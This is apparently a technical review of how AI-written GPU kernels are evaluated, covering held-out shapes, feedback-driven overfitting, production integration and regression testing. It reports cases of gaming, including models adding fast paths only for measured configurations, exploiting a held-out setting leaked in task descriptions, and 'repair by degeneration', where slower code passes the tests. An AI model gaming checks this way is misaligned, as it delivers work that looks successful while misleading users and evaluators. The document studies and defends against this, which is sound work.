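The reason to test kernels on unseen shapes is that a service running a language model receives requests of different lengths and groups them into batches of different sizes. *AKG kernel Agent* (2025) therefore supplements KernelBench, which uses fixed shapes, with a benchmark of 200 operators with changing shapes. If the contract covers such a service, a kernel that works at only one shape violates the contract.

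A neglected code path can be very slow. During the work described in *Ask, Don't Equip*, an attention kernel sent two common kinds of input to a simple fallback that didn't use the GPU's matrix units. The kernel scored 0.009 overall, where 1 matches the speed of FlashAttention-3, an expert-written kernel. The evaluator's 26 configurations included both kinds of input, so the agent could see the problem and fix it. The finished kernel scored 1.13 overall and 0.87 on its worst configuration. If the evaluator had left those inputs out, the agent would have had no reason to improve the fallback.

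### A search with one configuration held back

Gallego measured how often a search produces kernels that work well only on the configurations being tested. The study used 22 tasks for Apple's Metal language, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography, and three models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

Each search started from a working kernel. In each round, the model received the best kernel so far and the results of its last attempt, then wrote a new version. The harness ran this version on a few configurations, usually three, and kept it only if its score beat the current best. The score was the geometric mean, across these configurations, of the kernel's speed as a fraction of the hardware limit, or zero if any output was wrong. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the winner once on a held-out configuration, which could be a new size, a different mathematical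 setting or differently distributed data.

The contract required kernels to read such parameters at run time and to work for any valid value, and nobody asked the models to game the benchmark.

Of 65 searches, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting one on the measured configurations. Sixteen of these kernels (30%) didn't transfer, meaning that on the held-out configuration they were wrong or less than 5% faster than the starting kernel. Two of the sixteen returned wrong results, ten were slower than the starting kernel, and four were within 2% of its speed. Only two ran at less than half the original speed. In most of the failures, the user would miss the expected speedup and lose at most 12% of the original speed.

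Gallego sorts the problems into four modes, plus benign failures. The table shows one example of each and a kernel with no suspicious branch, and lists their speedups over the starting kernel.

| Kernel and model | Measured | Held out | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | Tuned for the measured setting only |
| Lookup argument, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong output | Bad constant in a branch that never ran |
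| Keccak hash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 | 15.7 | Special branch for the disclosed held-out setting |
| Bucket sums, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 | Suited only to evenly spread data |
| Carry-less product, Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 | Too many registers in the held-out mode |
| Number-theoretic transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 | No room for a speedup |

**Tuning only the measured branch.** Nine of the sixteen failures belong to this mode. The sumcheck task, a step in certain cryptographic proofs, multiplies the entries of several tables and adds up the products. All measured configurations had two tables. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a fast path for two tables and left an untuned general path for any other number. The held-out configuration had three tables and used a different number system, and the kernel ran it 10% slower than the original did. The task's rules forbade building such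 values into the code as constants, but the kernel didn't break them because it read the number of tables at run time and then branched on it. A kernel for this task can be fast on both kinds of configuration, since GPT-5.5's had a speedup of 10.1 on the measured ones and 4.28 on the held-out one.

**Errors in an unmeasured branch.** The lookup task does arithmetic modulo a prime number, and Gemini's kernel has a separate branch for each of two primes. Each branch multiplies by a precomputed constant to avoid slow divisions. The constant for the second prime should be 9,162,596,893, but Gemini's was too large by 5. The measured configurations used only the first prime, so the faulty branch never ran during the search. GPT-5.5 wrote the right constant and kept a speedup of 27.2 on the held-out configuration. The other kernel with wrong results had separate versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions.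 It used the 32-dimension version for all other dimensions, which gave wrong answers for 24 dimensions.

**Copying the held-out setting from the task description.** The descriptions of three of the twelve cryptography tasks mentioned the held-out setting by mistake. One named a particular variant of the Keccak hash, and Gemini's kernel contains a fast path for exactly that variant. Four such kernels did well on the held-out configuration, so they count as successful transfers and are not included in the 30% figure. However, their results are little evidence of how they would do on a setting that the description hadn't named.

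The bucket task sorts points into buckets according to random numbers and adds up each bucket. Gemini's kernel gives each bucket to one thread, which handles its points one at a time. This works well when the points are evenly spread, as they were in the measured configurations. In the held-out data, one bucket received about 38% of the points, so most of the GPU waited for a single thread. Opus 4.7's kernel relied on a similar assumption and fell from 8.36 to 1.18, which still counts as a transfer under the 5% rule.

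### The kernel without a suspicious branch

The slowdown to 0.34 came from a kernel that never checks which configuration it is running on. The task multiplies numbers without carries, which Apple's GPUs can't do in one instruction. Opus 4.7 rewrote the multiplication routine to use a table of 16 values per thread. In the measured mode, the compiler copies this routine into the kernel three times. The held-out mode needs 15 copies, so the tables no longer fit in the registers and spill to slower memory. The results remain correct, but the kernel takes about three times as long as the original.

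The held-out mode doesn't appear in Opus 4.7's written reasoning in any of the ten rounds. Gallego counts the case as tuning for the measured branch, while a second grader classed it as a strategy that happened to suit the measured configurations. It could equally be an honest optimisation whose effect on the held-out mode nobody had measured. A single timing in that mode revealed the problem, which reading the source for suspicious conditions would have missed.

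Two of the sixteen failures are benign. Gemini's number-theoretic transform was faster at the small measured sizes, where arithmetic limits the speed. At the larger held-out size, memory bandwidth limits both the old and new kernels, so improving the arithmetic could not increase the speed. In the second case, a wave simulation, both kernels already ran at 97% of the hardware limit on the held-out grid.

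### How much the study can support

If the 53 wins were independent, a 95% interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%. The true uncertainty is larger because the three models worked on the same tasks. If the two benign cases are not counted as failures, the rate falls to 14 of 53, or 26%. All results come from one chip, with one search per model and task.

Gallego repeated three of Opus 4.7's searches. A benign kernel for hash chains again reached a speedup of about 17.6 on both kinds of configuration. The new sumcheck kernel again ran at 0.89 times the original speed on the held-out configuration, but it had no special path for two tables. It was slow because Opus 4.7 hadn't optimised the arithmetic for the second number system. Since the held-out configuration changes both the number of tables and the number system, the special path in the first kernel may not fully explain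 that kernel's slowdown either. The third search, for the carry-less product, found no faster kernel.

A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned the causes, and the researchers reviewed them. A second model then graded 21 cases without seeing the first grades and agreed with the first on 15. They agreed on 18 when the only question was whether a case was gaming or benign. Most disagreements were over borderline cases such as the carry-less product.

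Gallego attributes the overfitting to selection pressure, because the search rewards only measured speed. The kernels' histories partly support this, since in the examples shown the held-out speed falls in the round where the special branch first appears. But the study does not compare the search with models that write a single kernel without one, and those kernels might also be fitted to the named settings.

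Gallego tested the effect of leaked settings more directly by rerunning the three tasks whose descriptions had revealed the held-out setting. Each model ran each task once with the original description and once with the setting removed. With the original descriptions, four of the nine winning kernels had a special branch for the held-out setting. Without the setting, none of those four searches produced such a branch, but one of the other five did. Its branch was for a 32-byte hash, probably because 32 bytes is a standard size that the model could guess. Hiding a setting is therefore not enough if it comes from a public standard.

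The effect on speed is much less clear. Seven of nine kernels passed the held-out test with the leaked settings, and eight of nine passed without them. On one task, a step in the encryption scheme Kyber, GPT-5.5's held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68 when Gallego removed the leaked setting, while Gemini's rose from 0.54 to 2.17 and Opus 4.7 went from a wrong answer to a speedup of 2.29. Gallego takes GPT-5.5's drop as proof that the leak had hidden a weakness, but with one search per condition, chance could explain changes of this size in either direction.

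### Why feedback wears out a test

Each result that a search receives tells it something about the test configurations, and the search can use this to raise its score without improving the kernel in general. Gallego gives a bound on how large the effect can be. Suppose a harness tests kernels on N configurations, and each score lies in a range of width B. With probability at least 1 − β, the winner's true average over all configurations is at most r below its measured average, where

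r = B · √(((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

and k is the number of bits of feedback during the whole search. A harness that reports only whether the new kernel beat the current best gives one bit per round.

The proof starts with a single kernel chosen before the test. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its measured average is more than r too high is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²). A search with k bits of feedback can follow at most 2^k histories, which together contain fewer than 2^(k+1) kernels. Multiplying the single-kernel bound by 2^(k+1), setting the result equal to β and solving for r gives the formula.

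With ten rounds of one bit each, three configurations and β = 0.05, (k + 1) · ln 2 is 7.62 and ln(1/β) is 3.00. Their sum divided by 6 is 1.77, and the square root of that is 1.33, so r = 1.33 · B. If scores run from 0 to 100, the bound for a measured score of 90 is a true average of at least −43, which is useless because scores can't fall below 0.

The small number of configurations causes much of the problem. Even for one kernel fixed in advance, with no feedback, three configurations give r = 0.71 · B. Reducing r to 0.1 · B would take about 150 configurations for that kernel and about 530 for the ten-round search. Gallego's harness actually returned three precise speeds per round, which count as 1,920 bits over ten rounds. With that much feedback, getting the bound down to 0.1 · B would take about 67,000 configurations.

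An upper bound can be far too pessimistic, so Gallego also shows that a search can exploit single bits in practice. Suppose a kernel can tell which of 12 equally common groups a configuration belongs to. The search makes the kernel faster in one group and equally slower in another, then checks whether the score went up. The result shows which of the two groups is more common in the test set. The search repeats this for all six pairs of groups, and the final kernel is fast in the more common group of each pair. Its true average is the same as before, but on a test set of 48 configurations its expected score rises by at least 3% of the range. In Gallego's simulation it rose by 14%.

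### What the bound assumes

The formula is valid only if the evaluator draws the configurations independently from the mix that users will run. Instead, evaluators usually pick a short list of round numbers, such as 2^16, 2^18 and 2^20, and the formula can't be used to estimate how well that list represents other sizes. Taking shapes from a log of real requests is better, but requests to the same model share most of their dimensions, so a thousand of them may contain only a few independent cases. The mix also changes when the service adopts a new model.

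The formula also counts only the feedback given during the search. KernelBench's prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, so the model has the exact input shape before the first round. A public benchmark may also be in the model's training data. If several teams use the same configurations and share their results, the feedback from all their searches adds up.

The bound therefore can't certify a kernel in most real evaluations, but it does show that more configurations, less feedback, and a final test on configurations the search hasn't used all help.

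### Results from unseen shapes

Younesian and colleagues ran the largest such test in AgentKernelArena. They gave 196 tasks for AMD GPUs to eight combinations of coding agent and model, three times each. The agents could see several input shapes per task. The paper's example, a normalisation kernel, has five shapes, and all of their dimensions are powers of two.

For each task, another agent then wrote eight configurations that the tested agents never saw. They include batches of one, sizes several times larger or smaller, awkward lengths such as 37 and 4,003, extremely long and thin matrices, and shapes from real language models. The harness ran both the original and the optimised kernel on them. The main measure, conditional correctness, is the share of tasks where the optimised kernel works, out of those where the original works, so the agent isn't penalised for limits the original kernel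 already had.

| Task | Conditional correctness, worst to best combination |
|---|---|
| Optimise an existing kernel in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA | 93.6% to 100% |
| Optimise an existing Triton kernel | 90.9% to 99.4% |
| Write a HIP kernel from a PyTorch module | 59.7% to 90.3% |

Younesian and colleagues conclude that agents often build particular sizes into kernels they write from scratch, and that this lowers correctness by up to 40%. Their examples are convincing. One kernel with a speedup of 9.6 reserved space for 32 rows and stopped with an error when it received 64. But most of the 40% drop comes from kernels that didn't compile, which the published counts for single runs show were included in the total. The figure is for Cursor with GPT-5.4, where 43 of 72 kernels (24 tasks, three runs each), or 59.7%, were correct at unseen shapes. Only 50 of the 72 compiled, and 7 of those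 50 (14%) failed at unseen shapes. With the best combination, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, all 72 kernels worked at the visible shapes and 7 (about 10%) failed at unseen ones.

The difference between the categories is therefore smaller than it appears in the table, at least for these two combinations. Optimising an existing kernel still seems safer, probably because the original code already handles many shapes. But the comparison may be stricter for kernels written from scratch, because they have no original kernel whose limits could excuse a failure, and PyTorch modules accept almost any reasonable shape.

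A Triton kernel written by Claude Code with Opus 4.6 returned values that were off by up to 4.70 at one unseen shape, with no error message to alert the user.

For tasks on which both kernels work, Younesian and colleagues also compare speedups:

gap = (mean speedup on visible shapes − mean speedup on unseen shapes) / mean speedup on visible shapes

If the speedup falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the gap is 0.25. For Triton kernels, the gap stayed within 0.1 of zero for every combination. For HIP kernels, some speedups were higher on the unseen shapes, by as much as 23%. A speedup can also be higher because the original kernel is unusually slow on those shapes. The evaluator should also look at the worst single result, because an average near zero can hide it.

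Smaller studies give mixed results. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), which introduced robust-kbench, found that optimised kernels for layer normalisation and for a small linear layer with ReLU lost performance at new shapes, while kernels for a block of the image network ResNet kept their gains.

Models can also fail to adapt a kernel to the input size at all. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), models wrote kernels for ten input sizes and chose nearly the same settings, such as the number of threads per block, whatever size the prompt gave. The kernels were about equally likely to be correct at each size, but the fixed settings made them up to 1.76 times slower than the best ones. Such kernels would pass a test for overfitting because the model never adapted them to any size, so good transfer to other sizes is worth little unless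 the kernel is also fast.

### Choosing configurations that a model can't guess

A held-out configuration is of little use if the model can guess it and write a branch for it. Kyber's calculations use a modulus, and public standards for this kind of cryptography contain only a handful of moduli, so a kernel can have a separate branch for each. If the evaluator instead draws a size at random from 100,000 possibilities, a kernel with branches for 12 sizes has a 0.012% chance of having a branch for the one drawn. In Gallego's study, held-out grids with sides of 192 and 1,536 exposed two overfitted kernels because the models had written fast paths for powers of two.

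Testing at a random size doesn't catch a kernel that has one path for all sizes below 10,000 and another for all larger ones, since that doesn't require predicting the exact size. It also doesn't expose assumptions about the data, such as evenly filled buckets. The evaluator should therefore also vary the distribution of the data and any mode that changes how the kernel compiles. These variations must all stay within the kernel's contract, because failing on an invalid input isn't a fault.

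Using a language model to write the held-out configurations takes little effort, but it may weaken the test, because a model may be better at predicting shapes it would have generated. Younesian and colleagues used Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, a combination they also tested. They keep the shapes private but publish the program that generates them. Drawing some sizes at random avoids this dependence on the model.

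The number of configurations also limits what a pass can show. If eight independent random configurations all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. With 60, that figure is about 5%. These percentages don't apply when the evaluator picks configurations by hand to cover likely faults, but the test may then find more faults per run.

Testing a kernel on many configurations also helps, even when the model can see them. Zang and colleagues combine different parameters, shapes, data types and memory layouts, and a kernel must pass every combination. For example, three shapes, two data types and two layouts would give 12 cases. Testing every combination leaves fewer branches untested, though a model can still fit its kernel to a fixed list of configurations.

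Another approach is to leave the test details out of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues removed the input code and dimensions from the prompts for the four hacks that had survived their other checks, and the regenerated kernels no longer contained the exploits. But this also withholds the shape information that they consider essential for fast kernels, so it is better suited to kernels that are required to be general than to kernels specified for a single shape.

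### Measuring speed there, and keeping the test fresh

A correctness test on the held-out configuration would have missed most of Gallego's failures. All nine kernels tuned for a measured branch returned correct results on the held-out configuration, but eight were slower there than the starting kernel. The evaluator therefore has to time both the candidate and the baseline on each held-out configuration, as carefully as in the main test. For a 15 ms kernel and eight configurations, this takes about 25 seconds.

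AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026) documents this procedure for AgentKernelArena. The harness runs both kernels on the same new shapes and reports conditional correctness and how much of the speedup remains. The private shapes go into a folder that version control ignores, so nobody publishes them by accident. Somebody has to start the test by hand after a run, and the ordinary score doesn't include its results.

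The search can also reject any candidate that is clearly slower at one measured size. This rule would have excluded one of Opus 4.7's kernels for the Ising model, a simulation of magnetism, which was 4% slower at both of the larger measured sizes. Gallego's harness kept that kernel because a gain at the smallest size raised the geometric mean. However, the rule would also reject trade-offs that a user might accept.

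Less feedback makes overfitting harder but also gives the model less help. Per-configuration timings can show which size needs work, as they did for the attention kernel with the slow fallback. A reasonable compromise is to give detailed feedback on a visible set and none on the held-out set until the search has ended. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a model learns which hidden tests it failed, it can adjust its kernel to pass them without fixing the underlying bug. The same happens when a developer reads the held-out results and starts the search again. Those configurations then belong to the visible set, and the next final test needs new ones.

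Finally, the evaluator should record why each kernel failed, because the remedy depends on the cause. If a simple bandwidth calculation shows that the baseline is already near the hardware limit, there is nothing to fix. Searching the source for branches on particular sizes takes seconds and can find many overfitted kernels, but it would miss both the register spills and the wrong constant. If the general path is slow, the remedy may be to keep the fast path and call the baseline in all other cases. The sumcheck kernel would then have kept its speedup of about 8x for two tables and run at roughly the original speed for three. This doesn't work for the bucket kernel, because the program would first have to find out how the points are spread.

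## Slowdowns and errors that appear after acceptance

Even timings on held-out configurations only measure how a kernel runs on its own. In production, the kernel is one step of a larger program, runs alongside other kernels, and receives whatever input sizes and data the requests contain. With the new kernel, the program may run only slightly faster, run slower, or return wrong results.

### How much of the running time a kernel covers

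Suppose a kernel takes a fraction f of a program's running time and its replacement is s times as fast. The rest of the program takes as long as before, so the speedup of the whole program is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a kernel takes 10% of a program's running time and becomes twice as fast, the whole program becomes 1 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 1.05, times as fast. Even an infinitely fast kernel would make it only 1.11 times as fast. This formula applies only when the steps run one after another. If a 3 ms kernel runs alongside a 5 ms transfer between GPUs, halving the kernel's time doesn't reduce the total time.

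A 5% gain may be hard to detect when timings are noisy. In *FASTKERNELS*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed whole models on dedicated servers, where repeated throughput runs of one model agreed within 1.5%, so a 5% gain would stand out. On a shared machine where single runs vary with a standard deviation of 5%, an evaluator needs about 16 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% gain, and about 400 of each for a 1% gain.

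Agarwal and colleagues measured f for whole groups of kernels. They profiled seven workloads on A100 GPUs and treated cuBLAS matrix products, cuDNN convolutions and FlashAttention kernels as already optimal. The addressable share is the share of time spent in operations that a generated kernel could plausibly improve, such as normalisation, softmax and embedding lookups. The third column of the table applies the formula, assuming the generated kernels are infinitely fast.

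| Workload | Addressable share | Largest possible speedup | Likely time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (distilled from DeepSeek R1), inference | 8.9% | 1.10 | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, training | 16.1% | 1.19 | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, inference | 16.8% | 1.20 | 1.2% |
| DLRM recommender, training | 41.9% | 1.72 | 6.2% |
| ResNet-50 image network, inference | 46.1% | 1.86 | not estimated |
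| ResNet-50 image network, training | 55.3% | 2.24 | not estimated |
| DLRM recommender, inference | 58.2% | 2.39 | 8.6% |

The last column multiplies the addressable share by the fraction of kernels that beat the baseline and by the fraction of running time that a typical winner saves. For recommenders, 5 of 12 generated kernels beat the baseline, with a median speedup of 1.552, so the combined saving is about 15% of the addressable time. The published table gives 1.3% to 2.5% for the three language-model rows because it applies the recommender results to them. Using the paper's KernelBench results instead (37% wins, median 1.235) gives the lower values shown here, which agree with the paper's summary of roughly 1%.

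These estimates treat every addressable kernel alike, but in DLRM inference one embedding kernel takes 37.4% of the time, so the result depends mostly on whether a model can improve it. Doubling that kernel's speed would make the program 1.23 times as fast. The language-model limits also depend on the assumption that nobody can beat the existing libraries. That is too strong for at least some attention workloads, since the attention kernel in *Ask, Don't Equip* was 13% faster than FlashAttention-3. Each workload also ran at only one batch size and shape, and each kernel's share of the running time changes with both.

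An evaluator who can't profile the program can estimate a kernel's share of the runtime by making the program run the kernel twice each time. If a 100 ms step then takes 110 ms, the kernel accounts for about 10% of the original time. The estimate may be low because the second run's data may already be in the cache, and the method doesn't work for kernels that overwrite their input.

A small gain can still be worth having. *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes Meta's kernel-writing system, says that marginal kernel improvements in the company's advertising service save millions of dollars in infrastructure costs. But an operator of that size can also do the hundreds of runs needed to confirm the gain.

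### Winning kernels inside real models

Oliaro and colleagues tested what happens when generated kernels replace the ones in production software. Each of their 384 tasks has the same interface as the corresponding module in a production library such as vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. A generated kernel has to beat the library's own kernel, which is harder than beating plain PyTorch.

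Five agents optimised 132 operators from 11 models over 6,900 agent-hours. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, the kernel-writing model Dr. Kernel, and two systems called KDA and AKO that direct Claude through a longer sequence of attempts. A kernel counted as a winner if it was correct on all its test cases and at least as fast as the production kernel on average. Each agent produced one set of winners by optimising every operator separately and another by building larger operators on top of its own smaller ones.

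The researchers then tested each set in each model with real requests, 110 combinations in all. Only 22 (20%) worked correctly without changes. When a set crashed a model or badly corrupted its output, they removed the kernel responsible and tried again until the model worked or they ran out of attempts.

Of the 245 removals with an identified cause, 211 (86%) happened because the kernel either didn't work with the compiler or crashed on inputs that the model produced during the run. For example, some kernels called C++ code that torch.compile couldn't analyse, and others assumed a fixed batch size, although batch size varies in service. Crashes are easy to notice, but other sets of kernels passed every kernel test and then made the image model FLUX produce pictures that contained only texture.

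In kernel-level tests, four of the five agents had average speedups between 1.6 and 6.6. Inside the models, average speedups for the working kernels ranged from 0.96 to 1.25. The kernels' small shares of running time explain only part of the drop, because the second range excludes kernels that had to be removed. The averages inside the models also hide large differences between models. YOLOv10, an object detector, ran up to 2.2 times as fast, while language models stayed within 6% of their production speed.

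A set of winners can even slow a model down. KDA's second set ran correctly without modification in OpenFold3, which predicts protein structures, but reduced throughput to 0.62 times the production level.

Testing in whole models also reversed the order of two agents:

| Result for separately optimised kernels | Claude Code | KDA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct kernels for whole layers | 20 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
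| Average speedup of these kernels | 4.74 | 3.05 |
| Models that worked after removals | 6 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Average speedup in working models | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Overall score | 0.35 | 1.11 |

The threefold difference in score overstates how much faster a user's system would be. The score multiplies speed by correctness and by the share of models that work, so a broken model lowers an agent's score twice. A user who kept the production kernels wherever a set failed would see the two agents differ by only a few percent. Leaving all production kernels in place would score about 1.00, which is higher than the scores of eight of the ten sets the agents produced.

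Oliaro and colleagues attribute KDA's advantage to its planning and review steps, because KDA and Claude Code run the same Claude model. But KDA also used a second model as a reviewer and about 40% more agent-hours, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

### Sizes, layouts and neighbours

Models call operators with many different inputs, which makes the crashes on unfamiliar ones less surprising. Oliaro and colleagues recorded 12.4 million operator calls from the 11 models, with 87,700 distinct combinations of settings and shapes. Their kernel-level test used 582 of these combinations, or 0.7%. It covered the smallest, median and largest sizes of each operator, plus the most frequent ones, which is more than most benchmarks do.

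Random data can also load a kernel differently from real requests. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In one layer with 128 experts, real requests gave some experts far more work than others, while random numbers spread the work almost evenly. Random text overloaded a few experts, but only 4 of the 16 busiest experts with random text were also among the 16 busiest with real requests. A kernel tuned on either kind of random data may therefore balance its work badly on real requests.

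*Agentic kernels in production*, from Baseten, a company that serves models for customers, describes a slowdown caused by memory layout. The image model FLUX.2 had a fast fused kernel for one step of its attention layers. A check in the Python code allowed the kernel only on contiguous tensors, whose entries lie next to one another in memory. In part of the model, the input was a slice of a larger matrix and wasn't contiguous, so the program silently used several slower operations instead. The results were correct, and a speed test on ordinary contiguous inputs would have timed the fast kernel.

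Baseten's agents wrote a kernel for that layout. It was twice as fast as the operations it replaced and cut latency by 2.3% in one number format and 4.0% in another. By the formula, the replaced operations had taken about 5% and 8% of the original latency.

The same calculation makes another of Baseten's figures doubtful. Baseten reports that four kernels with speedups of 1.13 to 1.22 cut latency on the image model Qwen-Image by 13.4%. Even if all four had reached 1.22, they would have had to take up 74% of the running time, which is implausible for small steps such as adding a bias or converting a number format, so the figure probably includes other changes. Baseten's headline reduction of 42.3% in "end-to-end latency" also matches the drop in the median time of one denoising step (from 245.6 to 141.8 ms), so the gain for a complete request may be smaller.

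A kernel can also cause problems when it shares a GPU with other kernels. One that is fastest when it occupies every multiprocessor can delay work that used to run beside it. Baseten reports that CUDA graphs and multiple streams can cancel a kernel's speedup or turn it into a slowdown. Generated kernels can also interfere with one another. In Oliaro and colleagues' tests, 26 of 71 winning layer kernels (37%) gave wrong results once the agent's own smaller kernels replaced the production versions inside them. When the agents rewrote the larger kernels on top of those smaller ones, the number of correct winners rose from 45 to 80.

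### Memory that the speedup doesn't show

A kernel can gain speed by using more memory, for example to hold a rearranged copy of the weights. Zhang and colleagues found higher peak memory in 28% of GPT-5.5's correct KernelBench kernels, and the risk grew with the size of the task. The kernels saved memory on 82% of single operations, 64% of short sequences and 36% of whole networks. For whole networks, the average kernel needed about 14% more memory than PyTorch.

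A new kernel's extra memory use may cause no problem in a test that has the GPU to itself. But a language-model server fills most of the memory not used by the weights with data about requests in progress. If the weights take 60 GB of an 80 GB GPU and the kernel needs 2 GB of working space, the server can handle about 10% fewer requests at once. Throughput may then fall even though the kernel is faster.

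Zhang and colleagues measure peak memory by resetting PyTorch's counter, running the kernel once, waiting for the GPU to finish and reading the highest value. The counter misses memory that a kernel requests directly from the GPU driver, so a safer check also compares the GPU's free memory before and during the run. Both measurements should use the largest batch the service accepts.

### Repairs that pass because they are slow

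When an accepted kernel fails in service, an engineer may ask a model to repair it. The model can make the tests pass by replacing the optimised code with simpler, slower code. Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026) call this "repair by degeneration" in *CUDA Beaver*. They gave seven models 213 broken CUDA programs, each with its error messages and tests, and allowed up to five attempts.

All seven models repaired fewer programs when a repair also had to be 1.5 times as fast as a reference version. GPT-5.4's success rate fell the most, from 55.5% with no speed requirement to 15.5%, while the smallest drop was 8.5 percentage points.

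Nobody asked the models to make the programs 50% faster, so most of that 40-point drop isn't evidence of degeneration. At the benchmark's default requirement of 0.7 times the reference speed, GPT-5.4 still repaired 43.7%, so only about 12 points came from repairs that were much slower than the reference. Programs that a model fixed only after a failed attempt provide more direct evidence. About a third of these repairs were slower than the reference, ranging from 9.1% to 56.2% across models. Even this doesn't prove that the model discarded a faster design, because a broken kernel has no valid running time to compare with.

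A repaired kernel can pass tests that check only correctness and still lose all of the speedup that justified accepting it. A repair should therefore be timed the same way as the original candidate, with the last working version as the baseline.

### Checks before and during rollout

Many of these failures depend on the surrounding program, so the evaluator should run the candidate inside the real serving framework before release, with its compiler, CUDA graphs and normal mix of requests. AMD's *GEAK v4* describes a kernel-writing agent that validates its results this way. The evaluator should test all new kernels together, because a kernel that works alone may fail when run with the others.

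One average speedup can hide a loss at the sizes that matter most. Suppose a kernel has these timings:

| Batch size | Share of the old kernel's running time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.9 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 64 | 10% | 3.0 |

The geometric mean speedup is 1.59, but the new kernel saves only 6% of the total kernel time. If the program keeps the old kernel for batches of one, the saving rises to 13%. Li, Khudia and Jin describe this practice at Databricks in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*. One kernel there was 1.6 times as fast as the existing one for a batch of four, and the team recorded it as safe only for that exact shape. A program that chooses kernels this way also needs a default for sizes nobody has timed, and the old kernel is the natural choice.

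To compare two versions of a whole model, Oliaro and colleagues give both the same text and count how often their most likely next word differs. They first compare two runs of the production version to see how much disagreement is normal. Comparing tensors isn't enough, since small errors can build up over many layers. Comparing generated text doesn't work well because two correct versions can pick different words early on and then produce entirely different answers.

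The test's threshold is lenient. A language model can pass if its choice differs at about 5% of positions, even when two production runs agree almost everywhere. Some sets that passed on gpt-oss-120b changed 1% to 2% of its choices. The test measures agreement with the old version, so it can't show whether the answers got worse.

A task benchmark can show whether a new version is less accurate, but its scores are noisy. On 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy, each version's score has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a one-point drop means little. The evaluator can learn more by comparing the versions question by question. If 15 answers became wrong and 5 became right, the score also drops by one point, but chance would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 4% of the time.

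The next step is a gradual rollout. Databricks' *Running LLM Inference at Scale* describes one for a new model at the company Superhuman. The team first sent the new system copies of real requests (shadow traffic), then compared it with the old one on live users, and later moved 80% of production traffic to it. The same procedure works for a kernel. If a kernel crashes on one request in 10,000, about 30,000 requests give a 95% chance of seeing the fault. A busy service reaches that number quickly with a small share of its traffic.

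The old kernel has to stay available as a fallback throughout. Catching the error in Python and calling the old kernel often isn't enough, because an invalid memory access can leave the whole process unable to use the GPU. The service then has to restart the process with the old kernel enabled. A fallback also doesn't catch wrong answers that raise no error, so the shadow comparison should continue on a sample of requests.

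### Retesting when the software or hardware changes

A kernel's advantage can disappear without any change to the kernel. Oliaro and colleagues compared two releases of vLLM that came out 127 days apart in 2026. The median model became 1% to 9% faster, depending on the GPU and on whether they measured throughput or latency. On B200 GPUs, gpt-oss-120b became 2.8 times as fast. A modified version of vLLM that ran this model twice as fast as the old release would be about 30% slower than the new release. Updates can also cause slowdowns. The throughput of one large vision-language model fell by 13% to 17%.

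The benchmark's maintainers therefore rerun the production baselines whenever a new vLLM release appears, and they prepare a new version of the benchmark if the baseline for any group of models has changed by more than 10%. A user who has accepted a generated kernel should time both it and the current library version after each update. If the library version is now as fast, the user can remove the kernel and no longer has to maintain it.

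Correctness needs retesting too, especially on a new GPU. The benchmark's own version of YOLOv10 reproduced the original detector's boxes almost exactly on a B200 (a similarity of 0.997, where 1 is perfect) but not on an H200 (0.461). The H200 run also improved latency 2.61-fold, but Oliaro and colleagues discount this because the output was wrong.

Most continuous benchmarks run when someone changes the code. *ClusterBench* (2026) instead keeps the compiled program fixed and repeats the measurement on computing clusters as the operating system, drivers, firmware and condition of the hardware change. For a GPU kernel, keeping one compiled copy helps to separate driver problems from compiler problems. If only the newly compiled version has slowed down, the compiler is the likely cause.

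### Small regressions in noisy measurements

Continuous testing of ordinary CPU software also has to detect small changes in noisy timings. *Detecting Performance-Relevant Changes in Configurable Software Systems* (2025) uses ten repetitions on identical machines and a threshold of 0.1 to avoid false alarms from measurement noise. It looks at individual configurations because a regression may affect only a few of them. But a high threshold also misses real losses. If a service gained 5% from a new kernel, a test that reports only changes above 10% wouldn't report the loss of that entire gain.

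Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms. With 500 tests a night and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, engineers would get about five false alarms every night and might soon ignore them.

Change-point detection makes better use of the data by arranging the results for successive software versions in order and looking for a point where the average shifts. Suppose single measurements vary by 2% and a new version is 2% slower. One run before and one after can't reliably show the difference. With 30 results on each side, the shift is about four times its standard error. But a test that runs once a night needs a month to collect 30 results after the change. Repeating the measurement as soon as a shift looks likely shortens the wait.

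*Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026) compares 12 change point detection algorithms on measurements from Oracle, SAP and MongoDB, using changes that people had marked in the data. It also cites earlier work in which change point detection greatly reduced false alarms. The measurements come from large software systems, not GPU kernels, so a team would still have to tune the method on its own data.

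On rented machines, other customers' programs add noise to timings. *Towards an Optimized Benchmarking Platform for CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) cites duet benchmarking, which runs the old and new versions at the same time on one machine so that disturbances affect both. It suits CPU programs that leave some cores free. Two GPU kernels running together would compete for memory bandwidth, so it is safer to alternate them.

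Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual decline. Five successive slowdowns of 2% would each pass a 5% threshold, but together they make the program about 10% slower. The team should therefore also compare every new version with the one it originally accepted, rerun on the current machine.

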